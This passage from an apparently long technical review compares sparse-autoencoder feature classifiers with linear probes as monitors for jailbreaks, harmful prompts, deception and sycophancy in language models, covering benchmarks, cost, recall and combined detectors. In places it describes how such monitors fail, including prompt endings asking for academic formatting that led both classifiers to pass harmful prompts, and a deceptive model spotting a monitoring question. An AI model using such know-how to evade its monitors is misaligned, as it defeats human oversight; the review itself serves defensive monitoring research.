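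Under distribution shift, logistic regression on raw activations generally did better. One task, recognising English sentences that contain the phrase "living room", illustrates why. The dictionary has a feature for this phrase, and that feature alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on familiar data. When the team translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the feature was completely inactive on the French phrase. The team tried 15 languages in all, and the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation. This makes it less likely that features would help a detector work in languages its training examples didn't cover, although features for broader concepts may do better.

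The researchers also tried something close to Marks's proposal, with a language model choosing the features instead of a person. On three of the shifted tasks, OpenAI's o1 read descriptions of eight features and ranked them by relevance, so the team could drop those that seemed spurious. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the third task needed all eight. Both gains were much smaller than the loss from the shift. Misleading features were apparently a minor part of the problem, and the relevant features didn't transfer well.

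Results on Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from a different group, were similar for standard conditions, scarce data, imbalance and label noise. The team also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better classifiers, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Using the same layer for every task may have been unfair to sparse classifiers. A concept might correspond to a single clean feature at some other layer, and the wrong layer would hurt a sparse classifier more than a linear probe, which can combine many weak signals. A reader raised this in the comments on Kantamneni and Engels (2025), *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. The reply was that the point was valid in principle but probably wouldn't make a big difference.

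### How a better baseline changes the result

Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in most of their tests, but Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had done well by taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. So the team repeated the comparison on 60 of its datasets with maximum pooling. SAE probes beat the raw-activation methods on 19.6% of datasets with maximum pooling, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token.

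But the raw-activation probes in that comparison still used only the last token. The team therefore built a linear probe that reads the whole text through attention pooling, with two learned vectors $q$ and $v$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $v$ scores each token as an ordinary linear probe would, and $q$ sets the token's weight $a_t$. When both the SAE and non-SAE methods could use either pooling or the last token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

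The hate-speech dataset shows the same pattern. The last-token probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.722, the best SAE probe reached 0.788, and the attention-pooled probe on raw activations reached 0.812. Most of the SAE probe's apparent advantage came from using the whole text, which a probe on raw activations can also do.

Kantamneni and Engels say that during the project they repeatedly found a promising result for SAEs, looked harder for a good alternative, and saw the advantage disappear. They had wanted SAEs to win, which makes the negative result a bit more convincing. Still, 8.7% is not zero, so someone with a particular harm to detect could reasonably try both methods and use validation data to choose between them.

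The choice of baseline matters in newer work too. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) compares feature classifiers with a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The classifiers easily beat this direction, but its AUROC was 0.546 on one model and 0.453 on another, both close to the chance level of 0.5. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how the features would compare with a trained linear probe.

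### Prompted probing

A linear probe can only use what the model happens to represent while it processes a text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested prompted probing, which aims to make the model represent more. This method adds a question after the text, such as whether the text contains violence, and trains a linear probe on the activation at the final token, just before the model would answer, so the probe doesn't need the answer. The question presumably makes the model gather the relevant information in one place.

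The two OpenAI researchers compared this with ordinary last-token probes and with max-pooled features from a dictionary of about 512,000. They used activations from a version of ChatGPT-4o. Their data included 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content, plus about 10,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative. They also used 10,000 of the model's answers to difficult factual questions, half of them wrong, to test whether a probe could detect the errors.

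Prompted probing and max-pooled features both beat the ordinary probe at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers. Prompted probing did best with few labelled examples, and the two performed about equally well with many. Combining them helped little. On film reviews, max-pooled features did worse than the last-token probes when there were few examples, probably because the model summarises a review's sentiment at the end and the other tokens mostly add noise.

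Tillman and Mossing conclude that SAE features are the better choice when there is no compute to spare for an extra prompt. This is one of the more favourable results for SAEs, but the probe on raw activations was a fairly weak baseline because it used only the last token. They also tried average and maximum pooling for that probe, and neither helped much, but they didn't try attention pooling, which had removed more than half of the SAE wins in Kantamneni and colleagues' test.

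Features also did less well on unfamiliar data. The team trained classifiers for harassment and violence on English passages and tested them on other languages, then did the same for a shift between conversations and other text, giving four cases. Max-pooled features did worse in two of the four than ordinary probes that had done equally well on familiar data, most clearly in the shift away from English. Prompted probing matched or improved on ordinary probes in all four.

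The drawback is the extra computation, because the model has to process the text again with the question attached. Putting the question last reduces this somewhat, since several questions can then share the computation for the text. Another risk is that a deceptive model might detect the monitoring question and change how it represents the text. An ordinary probe or a feature classifier avoids this risk because it uses activations from the original run, which doesn't include the question.

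There has been less testing on deception. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting it. Apollo also tried a form of prompted probing, in which the model is asked a follow-up question, and Tillman and Mossing describe this method's performance as strong.

### SAEGuardBench

The most negative results come from Rahman (2026), in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, which introduces a benchmark called SAEGuardBench. It compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. Probes on raw activations beat feature classifiers on every model:

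| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, SAE features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

Rahman found that the gap persisted at other layers, with wider dictionaries, with nonlinear classifiers and on test data that differed from the training data. Rahman suggests that SAEs discard directions that matter for safety but account for little of the variation in activations, and therefore recommends using a linear probe for detection and SAE features only to explain the probe's alarms.

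The Llama-3.1-8B result needs scrutiny, however, because an AUROC of 0.477 is worse than guessing. Reversing the classifier's scores would raise it to 0.523. A trained classifier should score close to 0.5 if the features contain no useful information, and normally higher if they contain some. The below-chance score could be noise, but the classifier could also have learned a pattern that is reversed in the test data, or the set-up could have been faulty, for example if the SAE was used with activations it wasn't trained on.

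The other studies make it more plausible that the 0.391 difference came from an error or an unusual protocol. Kantamneni and colleagues used published SAEs for the same size of Llama model, and their SAE probes were not far behind the raw-activation methods. Smith and colleagues also found a much smaller gap on jailbreaks, although with a different model. I would not treat the 0.391 difference as a measure of what SAEs lose until someone reproduces it.

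The perfect score on the 70-billion-parameter model should also be checked, because harmful and harmless prompts from different sources can differ in superficial ways that make them trivial to separate. Smith and colleagues had to remove such differences from their own data. The score may still be genuine, since linear probes did almost as well in the DeepMind study.

Rahman also trained classifiers on raw activations and features together. These reached 88% to 106% of the raw probe's performance, depending on the model. At the lower end of that range, adding features made the classifier worse, even though its inputs still included the raw activations.

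### Other comparisons from 2026

More recent studies also mostly find that SAE features don't beat linear probes, but the gap is often smaller than in SAEGuardBench. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the task from Kantamneni and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B. SAE features matched the raw-activation probe, with both scoring 92.21, but never exceeded it.

That study also tested DL-FISTA, a slower way of computing feature strengths. An SAE's encoder calculates all the strengths in a single step, while DL-FISTA searches for a good sparse combination of directions separately for each activation. It beat a TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. It beat the raw-activation probe on six, with an average gain of 0.2 points across all eight. A gain of 0.2 points is hardly a reason to replace a linear probe, but the results suggest that the fast encoder causes part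 of the SAE's disadvantage. The tests used only familiar data, so they don't show whether the slower method would transfer better.

In a real model, an SAE feature classifier might do worse than a linear probe because the model doesn't represent the target concept as a single feature. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) removes this possibility by using artificial activations built from known features. The task is to detect when each of the 4,096 most common features is active. Linear probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88 (F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high). The probes had a large advantage because they learned from well over a million labelled activations, while SAEs train without labels. Still, the result shows that SAE features can match the true features imperfectly even when those features are known to exist.

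A lower score may be acceptable if the classifier is easier to understand. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, in two Gemma 2 models. The feature classifier was less accurate than the linear probe, but it gave large weights to a few features and near-zero weights to the rest. The linear probe's weights were all small, so it wasn't obvious which to examine first.

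### What linear probes deliver cheaply

Linear probes are a demanding baseline because they already work well and cost very little to run. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured their performance and cost at Anthropic on prompts that seek help with biological weapons. The usual way to screen such prompts is to run a separate language model as a classifier, which can be expensive. For example, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

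The team trained its monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The harmful test set had around 4,000 dangerous questions in various disguises, some of them new, and 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break earlier safeguards. The harmless test prompts included many that sound dangerous.

A probe that averages the activations over all tokens did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because a short dangerous passage gets lost in a long prompt. A simple change fixed this. The probe scores each token, and the monitor keeps a moving average of the scores $s_t$:

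$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$$

The prompt's final score is the highest value that $m_t$ reaches. Suppose that four consecutive tokens in a 500-token prompt score 1 and all the others score 0. The plain average is only 0.008, but the moving average rises to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and then 0.94 over the four tokens. A single stray token would raise it only to 0.5, so this method is less vulnerable to brief false signals than taking the maximum token score.

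The following table compares the monitors. Anthropic could not publish the real compute figures, so those for the retrained layer and the two probes that use the least compute are illustrative.

| Monitor | Extra compute, relative to the main model | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.1% | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
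| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| Main model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |

The third row is a form of prompted probing. Unlike in OpenAI's results, adding the question brought no clear benefit over the moving average, and it took many times the compute. The large training set may explain the difference, since prompted probing helped most when labels were scarce.

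A cheap probe is also useful as a first filter, with a stronger classifier checking only what it flags. If the first stage costs $C_1$, the second costs $C_2$, and the first passes on a fraction $f$ of harmless prompts, the cost for harmless traffic is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

If the probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute, the second classifier uses as much as the main model, and the probe passes on 5% of prompts, the total is 5.1% of the main model's compute, compared with 100% if the second classifier checked every prompt. The team found that a moving-average probe could reduce compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in detection. More false alarms are acceptable from the probe here than if it were used alone, but any harmful prompt it misses goes undetected because the second classifier never receives it.

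These results came from a fixed set of attacks, and nobody in the study tried to defeat the probes themselves. An attacker who knows about the probes might find wording that keeps their scores low. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues didn't compare probes with SAE features, which could be vulnerable in the same way.

Nanda, whose team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

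### Recall at a low false-positive rate

Most of these comparisons report only AUROC, including the main results from Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Tillman and Mossing, and the scores in Rahman's table. Only an extremely high AUROC guarantees high recall at a low false-positive rate.

The guarantee follows from counting pairs. Let $A$ be the AUROC and $R$ the recall at a false-positive rate $f$. The missed harmful cases, a share of $1-R$, all score below the harmless cases that the detector flags, a share of $f$. Each such pair is in the wrong order, and AUROC allows at most a share $1-A$ of wrongly ordered pairs. Therefore

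$$(1-R)\,f \le 1-A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{f}$$

The DeepMind probe's AUROC of 0.999 means that its recall on that test set must be at least 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The raw-activation probe on Gemma-2-2B in SAEGuardBench has an AUROC of 0.949, which is too low to set a minimum, so its recall at the same false-positive rate could be high or zero. The same is true of all the SAE scores in that table, so the differences between them and the raw scores can't be converted into a number of missed cases.

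Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a better summary for their probes, the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate between 0.1% and 10%. They put the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits false positives more directly for a feature classifier that detects harmful prompts. It sets the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of harmless validation prompts trigger a false alarm, and keeps that threshold for the test.

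Among the direct comparisons, only *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate. It does so for linear, attention and SAE probes, on spam detection and on detecting dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B. The paper is mainly about what to do with 1 to 10 positive examples, so most of its headline numbers are averages over the five best probes of any type. We can't tell from these averages whether SAE features or raw activations did better.

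The spam results show that choosing a training method by AUROC can favor the one that catches less spam. On emails, training with 1,750 harmless examples instead of a balanced set raised the average AUROC by 0.045 and recall by 9.3 percentage points. When the same email classifiers were tested on text messages, the change again improved AUROC slightly, by 0.012, but lowered recall at the 1% false-positive rate by 3.1 points.

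## When feature classifiers catch cases that other detectors miss

A feature classifier that does worse than a linear probe on average could still be worth running if it catches harmful cases that the probe misses. Several studies report advantages for features on translated prompts, personal data, streamed text and images. However, most compare features with a fairly weak baseline, and few report recall.

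### Measuring added recall

Suppose a service handles a million messages, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector has 80% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector finds 80 harmful messages and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The service then adds a second detector and reviews every message that either one flags. This finds 10 more harmful messages and adds another 1,000 false alarms. Recall is now 90%, but the false-positive rate has doubled to 0.2%.

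The service could also have doubled its false alarms by lowering the first detector's threshold, which takes no extra work. The fair comparison is therefore between the pair and the first detector alone, both at 0.2%:

$$\text{added recall} = R_{\text{pair}}(0.2\%) - R_{\text{first}}(0.2\%)$$

If the first detector would find 92 harmful messages at the looser threshold, the second one makes things worse. If it would find 85, the second detector has added five cases, not ten. (85 is roughly what to expect if the scores of harmful and harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width.)

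This test needs a lot of harmless data. The harassment test set that Tillman and Mossing used had 373 negative examples, so one false alarm produces a false-alarm rate of 0.27%. Researchers often accept a rate of 1%. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of probes for malicious prompts, describes 1% as the rate at which deployed monitors run, and cites another team's probes that had 43% recall at that rate on unfamiliar data. Some real systems are stricter. The safeguard described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial.

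### Why the errors have to differ

If reviewers see everything that either detector flags, the pair's recall is

$$R_{\text{pair}} = R_1 + (1 - R_1)\,r$$

where $R_1$ is the first detector's recall and $r$ is the second detector's recall on the cases that the first one missed. The second detector's overall recall isn't in the formula. A second detector that catches the same 80 messages adds nothing, even though its recall is 80%. One that catches only 15 messages adds 10 if 10 of those are among the 20 the first one missed. For false alarms it is better if the detectors agree, because a harmless message that both flag needs only one review.

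A company can also average the two detectors' scores and set one threshold. This helps when a harmless message that gets a misleadingly high score from one detector tends to get a normal score from the other. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two scores within each class, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. For two equally good detectors, averaging increases the distance between the harmful and harmless scores, relative to their spread, by a factor of

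$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

With bell-curve scores and two detectors that each have 80% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the average does as follows at the same rate:

| Correlation between the scores | Recall of the average |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 93% |
| 0 | 99% |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* found this pattern with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and two separate language models trained as classifiers. The researchers set each detector and each pair to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then tested them on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges. The probe combined with the larger classifier let the fewest attacks through and did much better than either alone. Combining the two language models helped less, and their scores were more strongly correlated. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test set, which slightly inflates the pairs' results, but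 equal weights were nearly optimal for the best pair.

That experiment is a good model for testing SAE features, but the useful addition there was a linear probe, not a feature classifier. It will probably be harder for a feature classifier to catch cases that a probe misses, because both use the same activations. Bricken and colleagues hoped that classifiers on activations would fail in different cases from safeguards such as finetuning and system prompts, but that advantage would apply to probes as much as to feature classifiers.

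In the researchers' own study, one set of attacks also got past both the feature classifier and the classifier on raw activations. The researchers looked at what activated a feature that the feature classifier associated with harmlessness, and found three endings that ask for academic formatting. They added each ending to 300 harmful prompts, which made 900 attacks. Each classifier labeled almost all of these attacks harmless.

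### Translated and encoded prompts

Features had their best result in Bricken and colleagues' study on altered versions of synthetic prompts about biological weapons. The team had translated the prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in formats such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. On these versions, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. The gap was smaller on the original prompts, so the feature classifier seems to have depended less than the raw-activation classifier on how a prompt was written.

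In the one example the team describes, the feature classifier avoided a false alarm rather than catching a harmful request that another detector missed. A biology student asks about the long-term effects of pneumonia, in one version in full sentences and in another in text-message shorthand. The raw-activation classifier classified the two versions differently, while the feature classifier correctly treated both as harmless.

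Anthropic's raw-activation classifiers used only the last token or the maximum of each entry, and the team suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. The choice can matter a lot on unfamiliar data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations and tested them on a different dataset. A probe that averaged over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.774 and an attention probe had 0.755, but two last-token probes had only 0.687 and 0.686. Those differences are larger than the 0.06 that separated features from raw activations at Anthropic. A better probe could easily have matched the features there, though these results don't prove that it would have, because the tasks are different.

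The team didn't report recall. It also gave one combined score for translations and encodings, so we can't tell whether the features helped with translations, encodings or both.

Other evidence makes a general advantage across languages unlikely. Tillman and Mossing's max-pooled features transferred poorly from English to other languages, and the "living room" feature that Kantamneni and colleagues studied didn't respond to French. The training text for Anthropic's dictionary was heavily weighted towards biology, which may have given it features for dangerous pathogens that work in several languages. A published general-purpose dictionary might not have them. Detector rankings also commonly change between test sets. Kramár and colleagues found that no single probe design was best on every kind of unfamiliar data they tried with Gemini.

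### Toxic text in several languages

Gallifant and colleagues tested feature classifiers on 12 datasets that include jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. The classifiers often beat both a linear probe on raw activations and a simple classifier based on word frequencies. On a multilingual toxicity dataset, classifiers using all the features had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, while the raw-activation probe scored 0.80 to 0.85.

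However, the feature classifier added up feature strengths over all tokens, while the probe used only the last token. The study didn't include a pooled or attention-based probe, so the difference of about 0.05 could come entirely from using all the tokens.

The study reports F1, which depends on how common harmful texts are in the test set. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.90 if half the texts are harmful, but below 0.002 if only 100 in a million are. A gain from 0.85 to 0.90 on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work when harmful texts are rare.

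Gallifant and colleagues also trained classifiers on English and tested them on other languages. F1 was 15% to 20% lower than for classifiers trained on the target language. The signal was still usable, and in related languages the English-trained classifiers worked better than translating the messages into English first. Results varied a lot between languages and layers. On average, a classifier using only the 10 to 50 most relevant features did better than one using all of them, and the raw-activation probe was more consistent than the full feature set. Someone who has to choose a setup in advance might not get the advantage that features had in the best setups.

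Another experiment tested whether a small model can help monitor a larger one. Features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 were about as good as the 9-billion-parameter chat version's own features at predicting whether the larger model would answer a factual question correctly. F1 was above 0.8 when the question came with the right background text, but dropped by about 20% when the researchers replaced that text with misleading text. The raw-activation baseline was generally worse, but it again used only the last token.

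### Personal data at Rakuten

The comparison most favourable to features comes from a commercial system. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for personal data in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had an interest in the outcome, but it used stronger baselines than most academic studies.

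The detector runs Llama 3.1 8B alongside the model that answers the user. An SAE with 32,768 features processes activations from layer 12, and a classifier labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or none of these. For privacy reasons, the team could train only on synthetic messages. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data.

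Goodfire used recall as the main measure because a missed address would go on to further processing. The SAE classifier had higher recall on real messages than the classifiers on raw activations, and it lost less performance between synthetic data and real messages. The baselines included extensively tuned attention probes. Every token had its own label, so the comparison avoids the usual objection that the baseline saw only the end of the text.

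The recall comparison doesn't hold the false-positive rate fixed, so some of the advantage could come from flagging more tokens. This probably wasn't a large effect. In a separate comparison with prompting the same Llama model, the SAE classifier's F1 was 96%, which is possible only if precision is at least 92%. (Prompting reached 51%.)

Features seem to have helped for reasons that may not apply to misuse detection. On data resembling the training set, they beat raw activations in Japanese and in mixed-language text but not in English. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese, so its activations may be harder for a probe to use in that language. Goodfire suggests three more reasons why its results differ from earlier ones: the shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger, its dictionary was relatively small, and the task was to label tokens instead of whole prompts. The best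 SAE classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so the result isn't a comparison between two linear classifiers.

For comparison with a conventional detector, the team finetuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same synthetic data. DeBERTa matched the SAE classifier at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and beat it when finding at least half of the tokens was enough. Goodfire still sees a reason to use features, because a company that already runs the SAE can add new classifiers cheaply. Goodfire doesn't report whether the two detectors missed different messages, so it's unclear whether running both is worthwhile.

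### Stopping unsafe text as it streams

Chatbots usually show their answers word by word, so a safeguard that waits for the full answer may act too late. A streaming safeguard checks each token as it appears, but training one normally requires people to label which tokens are unsafe. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features so that only labels for whole texts are needed.

Their method starts with Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to classify complete texts as safe or unsafe. It takes each feature's maximum strength over every labelled text and gives the feature a score:

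$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{j,\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{j,\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{j,\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_{j,\text{safe}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the maximum strengths in each class. Ranking by the difference in means alone favors strong features, and dividing by the standard deviations avoids this bias. A feature that averages 2.0 on unsafe texts and 0.3 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.9, scores 1.7/2.4, or about 0.71. A weaker feature that averages 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, scores 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, and ranks higher.

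The method keeps the top 32 features. For each new token, it multiplies each feature's strength by its score, adds the results, and stops the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. The researchers call it training-free, although it needs a trained SAE and labelled texts.

NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 90.8 on prompts, compared with 84.4 for the best other streaming safeguard, and 84.3 against 77.0 on responses. The individual benchmarks give a less uniform picture:

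| Benchmark | F1, NExT-Guard | F1, best other streaming safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis (prompts) | 88.9 | 76.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 (prompts) | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (prompts) | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| SafeRLHF (responses) | 88.8 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails (responses) | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 (responses) | 82.9 | 82.7 |

NExT-Guard's advantage on responses comes entirely from SafeRLHF. Without that dataset, NExT-Guard would average about 82 and the best competitor almost 84. All 14 other safeguards, including those that read complete texts, scored below 64 on SafeRLHF, so its labels may follow a different definition of harm from the one those safeguards learned. NExT-Guard's features were chosen using examples from the training portions of existing safety datasets. If these included SafeRLHF, the method could have learned SafeRLHF's definition, and the gain may have little to do with SAEs.

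Fang and colleagues could have settled this by training a linear probe on Qwen3Guard's own activations with the same labelled texts, but they didn't include one. Some of the competing safeguards use internal activations, but those activations come from other models, and the safeguards were trained on other data. The study also doesn't report recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

The timing result is more distinctive. Annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and NExT-Guard tended to stop the text near that point. Two competing streaming safeguards tended to stop before anything unsafe had appeared, and the researchers suspect these safeguards were reacting to isolated keywords. NExT-Guard could therefore be less likely to cut off harmless answers that contain alarming words, but a probe that scores each token might do equally well.

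### Manipulated images

If a model accepts images, an attacker can also make small changes to an image's pixels that cause the model to describe something else entirely. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, which detects such changes using SAEs in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model for images and text.

SAEgis selects the 256 features whose activity increases most on manipulated images, then counts how many of them are active per image token. It flags an image if the average count exceeds a threshold, which is set using only clean images to target a 2% false-positive rate. The threshold is rough because it is based on just 100 clean images. Certifying a 2% rate would take at least 149 under the formula Gao uses for alarm thresholds.

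The main baseline in the SAEgis study compares an image's raw activations with the averages for clean and manipulated images. The study includes no trained linear probe or attention probe. When the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, the baseline did slightly better, with an F1 of 98.0 compared with 97.3 for SAEgis. When they came from a different dataset, such as medical scans instead of everyday photographs, SAEgis had 93.1% precision and 96.2% recall, while the baseline had 71.4% precision and 99.9% recall.

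SAEgis missed more attacks than the baseline on unfamiliar images, but it raised fewer false alarms. The precision and recall figures imply that the baseline flagged about 48% of clean images on average and SAEgis about 8%, although the target for both was 2%. The baseline's nearly perfect recall is therefore not comparable with that of SAEgis. The baseline's scores may still have separated attacks from clean images well, with only the threshold wrong. In that case, resetting the threshold on clean images from the new dataset would fix the problem without any examples of attacks. The SAE features may have been more stable, which is useful in itself, but the study doesn't show that they would catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

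A detector that performs poorly alone can still improve a combination if its errors differ from those of the others. In one experiment, the researchers selected SAE features using one attack and tested them on 100 medical images manipulated with another. An SAE at the start of the vision component caught 83 of the images. Adding an SAE from further along, which caught 56 by itself, reduced the total to 79. Adding one from the layer that connects the vision component to the language model raised the total to 90, even though that SAE caught only 30 by itself. False alarms stayed between one and three per 100 clean images. The exact numbers are uncertain because the test used so few images.

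### Adding features to raw activations

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so for any single token they can't contain information that the activation lacks, but they can make the activation's information easier for a simple classifier to use. Suppose a token measures 5 along a direction for pathogens and −4 along a direction for aerosols. A linear probe that gives both directions a weight of 1 outputs 1. A classifier with the same weights on ReLU features outputs 5, because the encoder sets the −4 to zero. Features pooled across tokens can also contain information missing from the last token's activation, but a probe that pools raw activations has access to the same tokens.

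Rahman's combined classifiers in SAEGuardBench reached 88% to 106% of the raw probe's performance, so adding the features sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Where performance fell, the extra inputs probably made it easier to fit chance patterns in the training data. The drop doesn't mean that the features removed information, since the classifier could have given them all a weight of zero.

If the percentages refer to AUROC, the 106% figure can't be for Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.3-70B, because their scores would exceed 1. On Gemma-3-4B, it would mean a rise from 0.922 to about 0.98, and on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.867 to about 0.92. Either would be a substantial improvement, but it didn't hold across models. Features apparently add little that a classifier can reliably use when it already has the raw activations.

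Training one classifier on all the inputs may also be a poor way to combine them. Averaging the scores of two separately trained classifiers, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, requires only one mixing weight, which leaves much less room for overfitting. Rahman's result doesn't rule out a gain from averaging.

Tillman and Mossing tried a small second-stage classifier without SAE features. It combined the output of a prompted probe with the model's own preference for answering "Yes" or "No" to the same question, and performed about as well as the better of the two signals. When they applied SAE features to activations from a prompted model, the best combination roughly matched max-pooled features without the prompt. They showed this only for harassment and measured it by AUROC, so they could have missed a small gain in recall at a strict threshold.

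The test by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 datasets has a different limitation. They chose one method for each dataset, so they measured the benefit of replacing a probe with a feature classifier. The test would not have shown whether the two methods missed different cases.

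## Why a dictionary can lose the signal a detector needs

A linear probe can use anything an activation contains, while a feature classifier can use only what the SAE's features express. The classifier can therefore miss a harmful request that the language model represents clearly. This has several causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

### Small signals in the reconstruction error

The training loss includes squared reconstruction error, so it mostly rewards an SAE for reconstructing the directions in which activations vary a lot. A direction with little variation barely affects the loss, even if it perfectly separates harmful texts from harmless ones.

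Suppose an activation is (3.2, 3.85) and the dictionary's only relevant feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The feature's strength is 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.85 = 5, so the SAE reconstructs the activation as (3, 4), with an error of (0.2, −0.15). The error's squared length is 0.0625, only 0.25% of the activation's 25.0625. But the activation's component along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the feature, is 0.25, while the reconstruction's is zero, so any signal a detector needs from that direction is entirely in the error.

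Suppose that harmful prompts measure +0.25 along this direction and harmless ones −0.25. A harmless prompt could have the activation (2.8, 4.15), which also gives the feature a strength of 5. A linear probe with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 can tell the two prompts apart, but a classifier that has only the feature's strength can't.

A second feature along (0.8, −0.6) would recover the signal, but the sparsity penalty can keep the SAE from activating it. With an L1 penalty of weight 1, activating this feature at strength $s$ changes its part of the loss from 0.0625 to $(0.25-s)^2+s$, which is larger for every positive $s$. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it keeps only the $k$ strongest features, so it could still drop one of strength 0.25.

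Smith and colleagues measured this kind of loss by comparing their linear probe for harmful intent with one trained on the SAE's reconstructions. Both probes could use every direction in their input, so a limit on the number of features can't explain the difference. Using reconstructions lowered performance by these amounts:

| Dictionary | Familiar test data | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
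| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, the probe did almost as well on the reconstructions as on the activations, so a developer who tested only on such data would hardly have noticed the loss. The SAE may have kept cues specific to the training prompts but lost part of a more general signal. If the figures are differences in AUROC, like the study's other results, the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions scored about 0.951 on unfamiliar data, which is too low to guarantee any recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

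Finetuning recovered only about a fifth of the out-of-distribution loss, but it closed about half of the gap for classifiers with few features. Concentrating the relevant information in fewer features may have helped more than restoring information the SAE had lost.

In SAEGuardBench, Rahman looked for the missing signal using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Within what Rahman calls the safety subspace, the second of these directions accounts for 13% of the variance in the reconstructions but 58% of the variance in the errors.

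This direction is clearly more prominent in the errors, but the percentages don't show how much of it the SAE lost, because errors are usually much smaller than reconstructions. If the reconstructions had nine times as much variance as the errors, 13% of the reconstruction variance would be about twice 58% of the error variance, and the SAE would have kept roughly two-thirds of the direction's variance. The analysis supports Rahman's view that SAEs discard low-variance directions that matter for safety, but it doesn't show that this explains the large gaps in the benchmark.

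### Massive activations

A direction along which activations vary enormously can also use up an SAE's capacity. In many models, early MLP layers write huge values into a few entries of the activation at certain tokens. These values help create attention sinks, tokens that receive attention largely regardless of their content. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation.

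Let $w$ be that direction's share of the variation, and suppose that the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly. Then

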